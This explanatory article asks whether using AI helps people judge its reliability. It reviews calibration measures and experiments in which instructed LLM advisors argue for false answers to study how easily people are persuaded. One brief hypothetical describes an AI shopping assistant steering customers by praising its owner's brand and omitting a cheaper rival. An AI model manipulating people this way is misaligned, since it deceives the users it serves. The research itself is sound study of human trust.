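# Does hands-on exposure to AI systems improve people's calibration about them?

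## What does it mean to be well calibrated about an AI system?

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person is 80 per cent sure of each of a hundred claims, about eighty of them will be true. Psychologists and weather forecasters developed the idea decades ago, and it has a new use now that hundreds of millions of people have taken up generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. The most familiar are large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on text and answer in ordinary language. LLMs give good and bad answers in much the same fluent tone, so users have to decide how far to believe them.

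Studies have found mixed results on whether hands-on exposure to AI improves people's judgment of it. Hands-on exposure here means direct use by the person whose judgment is being assessed, as opposed to reading about AI or watching someone else use it. Such use might be expected to help, since drivers learn what their car can do by driving it. The results are mixed partly because "judging AI well" covers several different skills and "using AI" covers several different kinds of experience.

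### Confidence, accuracy and telling cases apart

Calibration can only be seen over many judgments. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, opens with a typical calibration question about which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal, and how likely the chosen answer is to be right. A person who picks Panama with 70 per cent confidence is wrong, since Suez is much longer, but may still be well calibrated, because people who claim 70 per cent confidence should be wrong three times in ten.

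Overconfidence is average confidence higher than actual accuracy. A student who expects to pass nine exams out of ten and passes six is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured overconfidence this way in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that the person in each photograph was over 21. Without AI help, 79.5 per cent of participants were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

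Discrimination, unlike calibration, is the ability to tell cases apart, whatever the overall level of confidence. An AI model can be perfectly calibrated without it, as Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. For example, if a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60 per cent of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence scores can't be used to separate its true answers from its false ones.

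People can also lean towards one answer regardless of the case, which psychologists call response bias. A shop assistant who refuses every fifty-pound note will catch every forgery but also reject every genuine note, so counting only the forgeries caught would make the assistant look like an expert. Tests that ask people to spot AI-made images or videos therefore have to include genuine ones and count the errors on those too.

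### Three users and twenty answers

The usual way to put a number on all this comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they really believed. In its modern form the Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes:

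Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of judgments, pᵢ is the probability a person gives to judgment i, and oᵢ is 1 if the thing turned out to be so and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and lower is better. A person who is 90 per cent sure and right adds only 0.01 to the sum, while the same confidence in a wrong answer adds 0.81. Answering 50 per cent costs 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double today's.)

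Suppose an AI gives 20 answers, of which 14 are right, and three users each state how likely every answer is to be correct.

User A is impressed by the system and is 90 per cent confident in every answer. The 14 right answers contribute 14 × 0.01 = 0.14 and the six wrong ones 6 × 0.81 = 4.86, for a total of 5.00, or 0.25 per answer. User A would have scored the same by saying 50 per cent every time, as someone with no idea whether the answers were right might do.

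User B says 70 per cent every time. The sum is 14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49 = 4.20, and the score is 0.21.

User C looks at each answer and gives twelve of them a 95 per cent chance of being right and the other eight a 35 per cent chance. All twelve are right, as are two of the eight. The twelve contribute 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. Among the eight, the two right answers contribute 2 × 0.4225 and the six wrong ones 6 × 0.1225, which together make 1.58. The total is 1.61, and dividing it by the 20 answers gives a score of about 0.08.

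| | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 90% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| User B | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| User C | 71% | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.08 |

To calculate the values in the calibration error column, a researcher groups judgments by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The AUC ("area under the curve") column measures discrimination. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

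User B has the best calibration of the three. But User B rated all twenty answers at 70 per cent, the fourteen good ones and the six bad ones alike, so the ratings can't help in deciding which answers to pass on to a client. User C is slightly off on calibration, since the "95 per cent" answers were all right and only a quarter of the "35 per cent" ones were. Yet User C can accept the twelve answers rated 95 per cent, check the other eight, and catch every error.

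The Brier score measures both skills and can be split into parts that reflect each. If 70 per cent of answers are right, anyone who cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones will score at least 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is User B's score. User A's score is 0.04 higher, the square of a 20-point overconfidence. User C's imperfect calibration adds about 0.006, but sorting right answers from wrong ones subtracts 0.135. Brier's paper describes a case equivalent to User B's, in which it rains on three days out of ten and the forecaster says 30 per cent every day. The score is 0.42 on his scale, or 0.21 on the modern one, which is the best possible for a forecaster who cannot tell one day from another. Brier wrote that forecasters who give only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them are "fooling" only themselves.

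Experience with an AI could therefore improve judgment in two ways. Moving from A to B only requires learning how often the system is right overall. Moving from B to C is much harder because it requires learning what a bad answer looks like. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read an LLM's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, participants overestimated the models, as User A does. They were also barely better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions.

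Even the models' AUC is too low to filter out most errors without losing many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well calibrated system that is wrong a quarter of the time and has an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers, the system would have to withhold 52 per cent of its correct ones. A human reader with an AUC of 0.6 who filtered an AI's answers by instinct would do worse.

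### From belief to reliance

People's confidence in an AI is different from how they act on its advice, and they can go wrong in acting on it in two ways. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish misuse, where people rely on a machine inappropriately, from disuse, where they reject what it is capable of. AI researchers now mostly use the terms overreliance, for following an AI when it is wrong, and underreliance, for rejecting it when it is right. A driver who follows a navigation app down a flooded road overrelies on it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives an example of underreliance, a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis.

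It is easy to reduce either overreliance or underreliance by making the other worse. In the example above, a person who accepts all twenty answers never underrelies but accepts six wrong ones, while a person who rejects them all never overrelies but loses fourteen correct ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, therefore defines reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two common measures of reliance, the "switch fraction" (how often people drop their own answer for the AI's) and the "weight of advice" (how far they shift towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale). Both show how much people rely on an AI, but not whether that reliance is appropriate.

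Misjudging one's own ability can do as much harm here as misjudging the AI. In the experiment by Caplin and colleagues, less confident participants lost out more on photographs where the AI was wrong, apparently because they deferred to it, while more confident participants lost out more where it was right.

### What there is to judge

So far the question has been whether an output is correct. A closely related question is whether a person or a machine made it. Someone may be good at judging one but not the other. A copy editor, for example, may recognise AI prose at a glance and have no idea whether the facts in it are true.

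People judge a system's capabilities before there is any output to inspect. Someone who has seen a system write a decent wedding speech and is thinking of giving it a tax return is predicting its performance on one class of tasks from experience with another. People are calibrated about capabilities when such predictions are right as often as they expect.

Being well calibrated about an AI system also means judging whether it is trying to mislead, which is a separate question from whether its statements are true. A false answer may be an unintentional error, and a shopping assistant can steer customers without saying anything false by truthfully praising its owner's brand and leaving out a cheaper rival. People who are successfully deceived see no sign that anything went wrong.

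The last of the four judgments is about one's own performance with an AI. A person who solves 15 out of 20 problems with an AI's help but believes they solved 18 is overconfident about the joint result, even if all their opinions about the AI are sound. An accountant might be excellent at one of these four judgments and poor at another, so a finding about judgments of outputs should not be applied to the other three without evidence.

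### Why experience need not teach

Kinds of exposure to AI differ greatly in what people can learn from them. In mere use, a person asks, reads the reply and moves on. In use with outcome feedback, the person finds out soon after making a judgment whether it was correct, as when a programmer runs AI-written code and it crashes. Deliberate training uses exercises and scores to improve the judgment itself. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested this kind of training in *Training for calibration*, long before generative AI. It improved calibration, but the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

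The psychologist Robin Hogarth gave the classic explanation of why using something may teach people nothing, or teach them the wrong thing. He calls a learning environment wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and kind when feedback is accurate, plentiful and connects each outcome to the judgment behind it. On this account, people need a kind environment to develop good intuitions, though it doesn't guarantee them. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for detecting typhoid fever in its first stages by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true because his fingers carried the infection from one patient to the next, so each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

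Weather forecasting offers some of the best conditions for becoming well calibrated, because forecasters state a probability in the evening and learn the outcome the next day, several hundred times a year. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1981) reviewed the research up to 1980 in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found that experienced weather forecasters were quite well calibrated. Ordinary chatbot users, by contrast, don't write down how sure they are, and much of the time they never learn the outcome.

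People do not learn how reliable an AI system is from using it, because they seldom ask it for what they already know. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that most messages to ChatGPT are requests for information or practical guidance. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and 82 per cent of their final answers agreed with the LLM's. When they overruled the LLM, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the LLM was right on 39 per cent of those same questions.

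If an AI is right 70 per cent of the time and a user notices only one in six of its wrong answers, 19 out of 20 answers will seem fine, and the AI will appear to be 95 per cent reliable. After 2,000 answers, the user's estimate will be no closer to the truth, but the user will have far more evidence for it and good reason to feel sure. Hogarth and colleagues warn that a larger sample might not help when what people see differs systematically from what they need to know. They give the example of a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores and never finds out how the rejected ones would have done. The AI user is worse off than the manager, because the unnoticed errors are counted as successes instead of just being missing from the record.

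Other features of wicked learning environments fit AI use almost as well. A writer who polishes every AI draft before sending it out cannot tell how much of the praise is due to the draft. Lessons from experience also stop applying when conditions change without the learner noticing, and AI companies replace their models often. People may also attend to a cue that has nothing to do with the outcome. Steyvers and colleagues found, for example, that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hogarth and colleagues also describe the "hot stove" effect, in which an early bad result puts people off an option for good, so they never collect the evidence that would correct them. A lawyer who caught a chatbot inventing a citation in 2023 and has not used one since is judging AI by a system that no longer represents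 the field.

All this is consistent with people learning from using AI, but it gives a reason to expect that whether they learn depends on feedback. In randomised experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people came to trust a reliable AI advisor more than an unreliable one only when they received feedback on the correct answers.

### Reading the studies

The easiest way to study exposure is to compare people who use AI with people who do not. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, asked 104 German-speaking adults to sort 50 pictures into real photographs and AI-made images and to rate their confidence each time. Participants who never used AI tools had the best Brier score, 0.207 against 0.272 for regular users. This difference alone does not show that using AI makes people overconfident.

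The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Nobody assigned participants to use or avoid AI, so the results may reflect selection. Those who took up AI may have been younger, keener on technology or more self-assured to begin with. If self-assured people are drawn to AI, regular users will look overconfident even if AI has no effect on them. The sample also included only 14 never-users, and they had the lowest accuracy of any usage group, at 29.5 pictures out of 50 against about 32 for the others. Their good score thus reflects modest confidence more than accuracy. The confidence scale is another problem, because it ran from 0 ("not confident at all") to 100, while a pure guess between two options is right half the time. Read as a probability, a rating of 0 means the participant was certain of being wrong, which is surely not what an unsure participant meant.

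Random assignment addresses selection bias. When a computer randomly decides who gets the AI, the two groups will be alike on average, even in traits nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them is due to the AI or to chance. Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned 493 participants to get AI help and 239 to go without it. The AI help raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from a base of about 65.5 percent.

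Random assignment protects against selection only for the variable that was assigned, however. The same experiment found that better calibrated participants gained more from the AI, but the researchers could not assign calibration at random. They compared people who already differed in it, holding constant their initial accuracy and their score on a reasoning test, which is careful but weaker evidence. Experiments also mostly capture brief exposure. Participants in this one took about 25 minutes, and researchers can hardly assign people at random to three years of daily use. Surveys of users and non-users capture long-term use but suffer from selection, so conclusions are much safer when both kinds of study agree.

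Trust ratings call for particular caution. Many studies ask people to rate their trust in a system, for example from one to seven, and report whether it rose or fell. Whether that change improves calibration depends on how accurate the system is, which the rating doesn't measure. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them, and may rely heavily on one they distrust because they have no alternative. Most of the experiments they reviewed therefore have participants answer alone before seeing the AI's advice, because otherwise a researcher couldn't tell whether someone followed the AI or already agreed with it.

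Some of the overconfidence found in such experiments may also come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose theirs so that easy and hard ones were about equally common for the LLM, and the two models in the multiple-choice experiments were right only 55 and 50 per cent of the time. People who had mostly asked chatbots easier questions would overestimate them in this test even if their everyday impression was accurate. This objection applies less to the finding that participants could hardly tell good answers from bad, because AUC compares right answers with wrong ones and does not depend on how many there are of each.

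## Do people learn how reliable a model is by using it?

Multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that people tend to overrate what an LLM tells them at first. People who judged an LLM's short answers to trivia questions were just as poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Another 179 people read explanations that opened with a statement of confidence, such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and their own confidence rose and fell with the wording. When the researchers kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. People can therefore use a system's signals of doubt when they are reliable, and the lack of such signals explains part of the poor judgment in the other experiments. But the participants' own answers did not become more accurate.

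Those experiments measured people's judgment at one moment. To find out whether use improves it, researchers have to control how reliable the system is, let people use it repeatedly, and see whether their reliance comes to match its reliability. Older research on computer advice had mixed results. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people wrongly avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's. If algorithm aversion held for LLMs, use would make people too wary, because sooner or later every user sees an error. But the computers in this research mostly gave advice in fixed forms, such as a choice between two options, while an LLM can argue for its answer and reply to objections.

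### Five conversations with an advisor

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on repeated conversations with an LLM. In the first, 123 psychology students at a US university answered 30 questions, each with two options and one right answer, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Fifteen questions were about physics, six about probability, five about general facts and four about logic. The researchers wanted questions that people find hard and argue about. One asked what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone in a canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the water. The level goes down, but only 19 per cent of an earlier test group got this right. That group averaged 47 per cent correct, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

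Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes per question and answered them again. The advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, true or false. The students did not know this, but their instructions warned that the advisor might not always be correct.

The first four conversations established the advisor's track record. About a third of the students got an advisor that argued for the right answer every time, a third got one that was right half the time, and the rest got one that was wrong every time. The researchers picked two questions that the student had confidently answered correctly and two that the student had confidently answered incorrectly. The advisor agreed with the student on two of the four and disagreed on the others. Students saw the correct answer after each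 conversation, so they had outcome feedback, but they got no training in how to judge an advisor.

The fifth conversation was the test. It covered the question the student was least confident about, and the advisor always argued against the student's original answer. The researchers counted how many students switched answers.

Some people would have switched anyway, since a person who is guessing may guess differently the second time. Jones and colleagues estimated that chance as

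(1 − c) / 2

where c is the student's confidence in the original answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain (c = 1) never switches by chance, and someone with no idea (c = 0) switches half the time. The average confidence on the fifth question was 21 per cent, so about 40 per cent of students would have switched by chance.

Ninety-five per cent of the students switched when the advisor had always been right, compared with 80 per cent when it had been right half the time and 61 per cent when it had always been wrong. The students were learning from one conversation to the next. When the advisor disagreed with them, the share who gave in to the always-wrong advisor fell from 56 per cent in the first conversation to 35 per cent in the fourth, while the share who gave in to the always-right one rose from 80 to 95 per cent.

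But they were learning much less than the evidence allowed. If an advisor is always wrong on questions with two options, the other option is always correct. A student who had noticed the pattern could have rejected the advisor's answer without knowing any physics, but most accepted it.

The fifth conversation also raised students' average confidence across the three groups from 21 to 76 per cent, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent. The advisor was arguing for the truth only about half the time at this point, so students could have become more accurate only by telling its good arguments from its bad ones.

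### Without feedback

In their second experiment, Jones and colleagues repeated the first with 128 more students but did not show them the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, 90 per cent switched to the always-right advisor's answer, 88 per cent to the half-right advisor's and 89 per cent to the always-wrong advisor's. Reliance did not change systematically over the conversations in any group.

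The researchers had expected some learning even here, because earlier experiments with human advisors had found it. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate the dates of historical events with the help of an advisor. Even someone who doesn't know the exact year can tell that an advisor who puts the US constitution in 1450 is a poor one. A wrong choice between two options isn't obvious in this way, and an LLM can make it sound reasonable.

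Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found another way people learn whom to trust without feedback. They come to trust advisors who confidently agree with them, which works well as long as they are usually right themselves. Jones and colleagues deliberately prevented this by choosing questions so that each student was right about exactly half of them and the advisor agreed exactly half the time. Their experiment is therefore a harsh test of learning without feedback. A nurse who asks a chatbot about wound care is right about most of what she feels sure of, so she can trust the chatbot less when it contradicts her. Someone who asks about a subject they have never studied is closer to the students' position.

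The students did notice some of the false claims. In the first conversation, before the advisor had any record, 84 per cent of those who disagreed with it switched to its answer when it was arguing for the truth, against 57 per cent when it was arguing for a falsehood (the figures combine the first two experiments). Students without feedback also rated the always-right advisor as wrong less often than the other two, but they relied on all three equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor is unreliable. If so, users can repeatedly reject bad answers without lowering their opinion of the system.

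Whether people noticed falsehoods depended on their prior knowledge. Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments and estimated that the truth had an advantage over falsehood of only about one percentage point among people who were 50 per cent confident in their original answer, and about 17 points among people who were 90 per cent confident. Students who described themselves as knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but students who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

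### The same bad advisor, two different results

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students may have differed. The third avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It also compared conversations to hints, in which the advisor wrote a single line naming the correct answer, with no argument.

The table gives the share of students who adopted the advisor's answer on the last question in these three experiments.

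| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Advisor always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation, student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: conversation, student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, student sure | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: conversation, student sure | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare hint, student sure | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
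| 3: bare hint, student sure | No | 19% | – | 16% |

The advisor's track record again mattered only when people got feedback. With feedback, students followed a reliable advisor far more often than an unreliable one. Without it, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and for conversations students followed the always-wrong advisor slightly more often.

The always-wrong advisor won over 61 per cent of students in the first experiment and 21 per cent in the third, although both groups had just watched it fail four times running. The main reason is the choice of the last question. In the first experiment it was the one each student was least sure of. In the third it was a question that the student had answered correctly and with the greatest confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the advisor argued for the wrong answer. By the formula above, only about 3 per cent of such students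 would switch by chance. The advisor therefore beat chance by about 21 percentage points in the first experiment and by about 18 in the third. It also shifted students' confidence towards its answer by similar amounts, 19 and 24 points. Students in the third experiment had not seen through the advisor any better, but they had a firm belief of their own to set against it. (With some fifty students in the group, the 18-point margin falls just short of statistical significance.)

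The advisor that had always been right did more harm in this experiment. After four good answers it gave a wrong one, and two-thirds of the students abandoned a correct answer that most of them had been almost certain of. Following its advice was reasonable given its perfect record, but a track record helps only as long as the system keeps behaving as before.

Bare hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but feedback changed how students treated both in much the same way. Jones and colleagues take this to mean that students were simply learning whether the advisor's choice is a good sign of the right answer. Conversation had a separate persuasive effect. The effect of track record did not differ significantly between hints and conversations, but the question-by-question results suggest a possible difference. When students could see the correct answers, the share who followed an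 always-wrong hint fell from 29 per cent on the first question to 4 per cent on the fourth, while the share who followed an always-wrong conversation fell only from 61 to 42 per cent.

### Trust starts high

The fourth experiment compared LLMs with people as advisors. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online, with an average age of 37, and gave 263 of them either GPT-5 or another participant as an advisor. Both kinds of advisor had the same instructions, to argue for an assigned answer. Nobody knew in advance which kind they had, although 94 per cent of those talking to GPT-5 guessed correctly afterwards. Everyone received feedback.

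In the first conversation, before the advisor had any record, 83 per cent of people who disagreed with GPT-5 adopted its answer, compared with 50 per cent of those who disagreed with a human advisor. By the fifth conversation, 90 per cent followed GPT-5 if it had always been right, and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

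The human advisors may have done poorly because of their explanations. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5. One told a partner that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". The feedback then confirmed the answer, but the partner had already heard the false explanation.

Jones and colleagues had expected reliance on a good advisor to build up over the conversations. Reliance on the always-right GPT-5 rose from 83 to 90 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. A second comparison, which adjusted for the advisor arguing for the truth more often in the first conversation, found a larger rise, from 74 to 90 per cent, though the researchers had not planned this test in advance. They conclude that trust in LLMs starts high, so accurate answers have little room to raise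 it, and that only visible errors lower it.

"Trust" may be the wrong word for some of this. In the third experiment, about 30 per cent of students who received feedback followed a bare hint on their first question when its source was openly labelled as an LLM. After a conversation, between 61 and 74 per cent gave in on the first question. Students did not start with great faith in anything called an LLM, and the arguments seem to have persuaded them. Experience may not correct this, because a user can revise their opinion of a system after a few bad results and still find its next argument just as persuasive.

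The results only partly fit algorithm aversion. People relied less on the LLM after seeing it fail, as Dietvorst and colleagues would have predicted, but in the first experiment they underreacted to its errors, whereas algorithm aversion would mean overreacting.

Several features of the experiments limit how far these findings generalize. Most participants were psychology students in their early twenties, and Jones and colleagues paid nobody for accuracy, so people with money or health at stake might be more careful. Participants had five conversations of a minute or two each in one sitting, and the results may not hold after months of use. The advisors were also instructed to argue for wrong answers, and nobody knows whether the mistakes an ordinary chatbot makes without such instructions are easier or harder to catch. All the questions were puzzles of a similar kind, so the students never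 had to use an advisor's record in one field to guess its reliability in another. When people make such guesses, they often rely on human projection, the assumption that what is hard for them is hard for an AI.

Real systems are also harder to learn about because modern LLMs answer most everyday questions correctly, whereas people quickly spot an advisor that is always wrong once they see the correct answers. Suppose one system is right 95 per cent of the time and another 85 per cent. Someone who checks five answers will find no errors 77 per cent of the time with the better system and 44 per cent of the time with the worse one. Even with perfect feedback, a user would need to check dozens of answers to tell the two apart with any confidence.

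### The description and the model

The students in these experiments were given an advisor with no name or reputation, but outside the laboratory, most people have read or heard something about a model before they first try it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using a model corrects the impression left by a misleading description of it.

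The 162 participants were Americans recruited online. Each used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. The oldest were GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, participants read a web page listing a model's name, its release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page accurately described the model they would use. Another third read about a stronger model from the same family, and the remaining third read about a weaker one.

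Participants then worked with the model to produce an image as close as possible to a target picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and make up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before and after the session, they rated how useful and easy to use the model was, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how intelligent it seemed, from 1 to 7.

Before using the model, people rated its intelligence in line with the description they had been given. The average rating was 5.46 in the oversold group, 5.33 in the group given an accurate description and 4.79 in the undersold group. After the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

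If participants' ratings had come to reflect the models they actually used, the gap would have reversed rather than just closed, with the undersold group giving the higher ratings. Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst one, so the oversold group mostly used weak models and the undersold group mostly used strong ones. The quality of the finished work depended on the model's real strength and was unaffected by the description.

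Morabito and colleagues found that the description influenced frequent chatbot users about as much as occasional ones, although with 162 participants they could have missed a modest difference.

They also looked at what was associated with changes in participants' ratings of the model's usefulness and intelligence. They used standardised coefficients, which give the change in one measure, in standard deviations, that accompanies a one-standard-deviation change in another. Whether the model had met participants' expectations had a coefficient of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence. Growth in participants' confidence that they could do the tasks with the model had coefficients of 0.47 and 0.36. The quality of the work they produced with it had no detectable association with the change in either rating (−0.01 and 0.11).

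There are two reasons to be cautious about this last result. First, GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades agreed only weakly with those of human judges (a correlation of about 0.30), although the human judges agreed with one another no better. Noise in a measure of quality makes its link with anything else look weaker than it is, though these grades were still good enough to separate the strong models from the weak ones. Second, the link with expectations may be partly an artifact, since a person who has just said that a model exceeded expectations is likely to rate it higher than before.

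The tasks probably contributed as well. Participants could not easily tell whether a joke about a set of initials was the best that a good model could have helped them write, so they had little to learn from except how the session felt. On this task, those who had read an exaggerated description of the model sent more and shorter messages and submitted phrases closer to the model's own wording, while those who had read one that undersold it wrote longer messages and paused longer between them. People who expected a great deal from the model may therefore have had a different experience of it as well as a different opinion.

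### What users say about their own learning

Many users are convinced that practice has taught them when to trust an LLM. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, who answered open questions about ChatGPT. About two-thirds of those who used LLMs said they had come across hallucinations, which are false statements that an LLM presents as plausible fact. Of the users, 49 per cent said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a small loss of trust and 31 per cent a large one. One respondent described "great trust with a healthy degree of skepticism".

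Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the context rather than distrust LLMs altogether. Respondents described checking more when a mistake would have serious consequences, when they knew little about the subject, or when an answer seemed odd. Some of this may be the same kind of learning that Jones and colleagues could produce only with feedback, since people who use ChatGPT for their own work sometimes find out that it was wrong.

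However, much of what the respondents described is not calibration. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". It makes sense to check an answer more carefully when more depends on it, but an LLM isn't more accurate about film trivia because the user doesn't mind a mistake. A calibrated user would be equally doubtful whether or not a mistake mattered, and would check less when it didn't.

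Self-reports also include only the errors people noticed. Among those who had encountered hallucinations, more than half said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. Errors in well-written answers would not show up in such accounts, and 14 per cent of users were not sure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

A few respondents lost trust in AI while filling in the survey by Ryser and colleagues. It included an example of a hallucination, from which they learned something they had not learned from using AI themselves. One wrote that the example made them doubt every answer AI had ever given them. Another had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and was wondering whether to give it up.

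People also do not always do what they say they do. Some respondents claimed to verify everything, then mentioned relying on ChatGPT's summaries without checking them. In all, 89 per cent said they always or sometimes checked its output. Ryser and colleagues cite a worldwide survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide.

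Jones and colleagues recorded what participants did and then asked them about the advisor. In their first experiment, students rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although 61 per cent of them had just followed its advice. Their opinions were better calibrated than their decisions, so a survey that asks only for opinions will tend to make users look more discerning than they are when an answer is in front of them. Self-reports are still useful for learning which cues people look for and which experiences they remember, and Ryser and colleagues did not claim to measure accuracy.

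### Longer use

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure trust calibration right after people have used a system, so evidence about weeks or months of use is scarce. The few longer studies mostly find that trust grows. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students at the University of California San Diego who were learning to use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes and explains code. Half of them had never used it. They answered the same trust questionnaire before a lecture on Copilot, after it, and again after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

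Average trust rose throughout. Students said that they trusted Copilot more after seeing it write correct code, and less after seeing it make mistakes. After the project, many also stressed that checking and correcting its work takes a competent programmer. This judgment is more specific than "it is good" or "it is bad", and students could have good grounds for it, because faulty code often fails when someone runs it. The first rise in trust was due partly to teaching, though, because the lecture had also covered how language models work. Shah and colleagues did not measure how often Copilot was right for each student, so the higher trust may have corrected earlier wariness or been the start of overreliance.

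Other long studies also leave it unclear whether people learn how reliable a model is by using it. In a field study summarised in *Open Questions*, Kahr and colleagues found that logistics professionals came to trust an AI system more over time even though they recognised its imperfections. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that participants questioned in three waves may have come to rely too much on AI for complex technical tasks, where their trust exceeded their ability to check the results.

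Chess gives AI users some of the clearest feedback available, since a computer can show a player where a move went wrong as soon as the game is over. Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players' use of this feedback over time. Even in this setting, some players improved and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to use the feedback.

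## Does seeing an AI succeed or fail help people predict what else it can do?

People use a chess program for one kind of task, but they ask an LLM for recipes, contracts and computer code. They can't test it on every task beforehand, so they have to guess what it can do from the few things they have seen it do. These guesses are reliable only if success on one task is evidence of success on another, and with AI it often isn't.

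### The jagged frontier

The usual name for this problem, the "jagged frontier", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One set of consultants came up with a new product and planned its launch, in 18 steps. The others worked on a business case that involved comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes, and the researchers had chosen it because GPT-4 would get it wrong.

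On the product task, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more of the steps, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work of 40 per cent higher quality. On the business case, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Business Data Solutions, 2026) gives the shares as 84.5 per cent correct without AI and 60.0 and 70.6 per cent in the two AI groups. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the AI groups also finished the case faster and wrote recommendations of higher quality, though more of them were wrong. The consultants therefore had little to suggest that anything had gone wrong.

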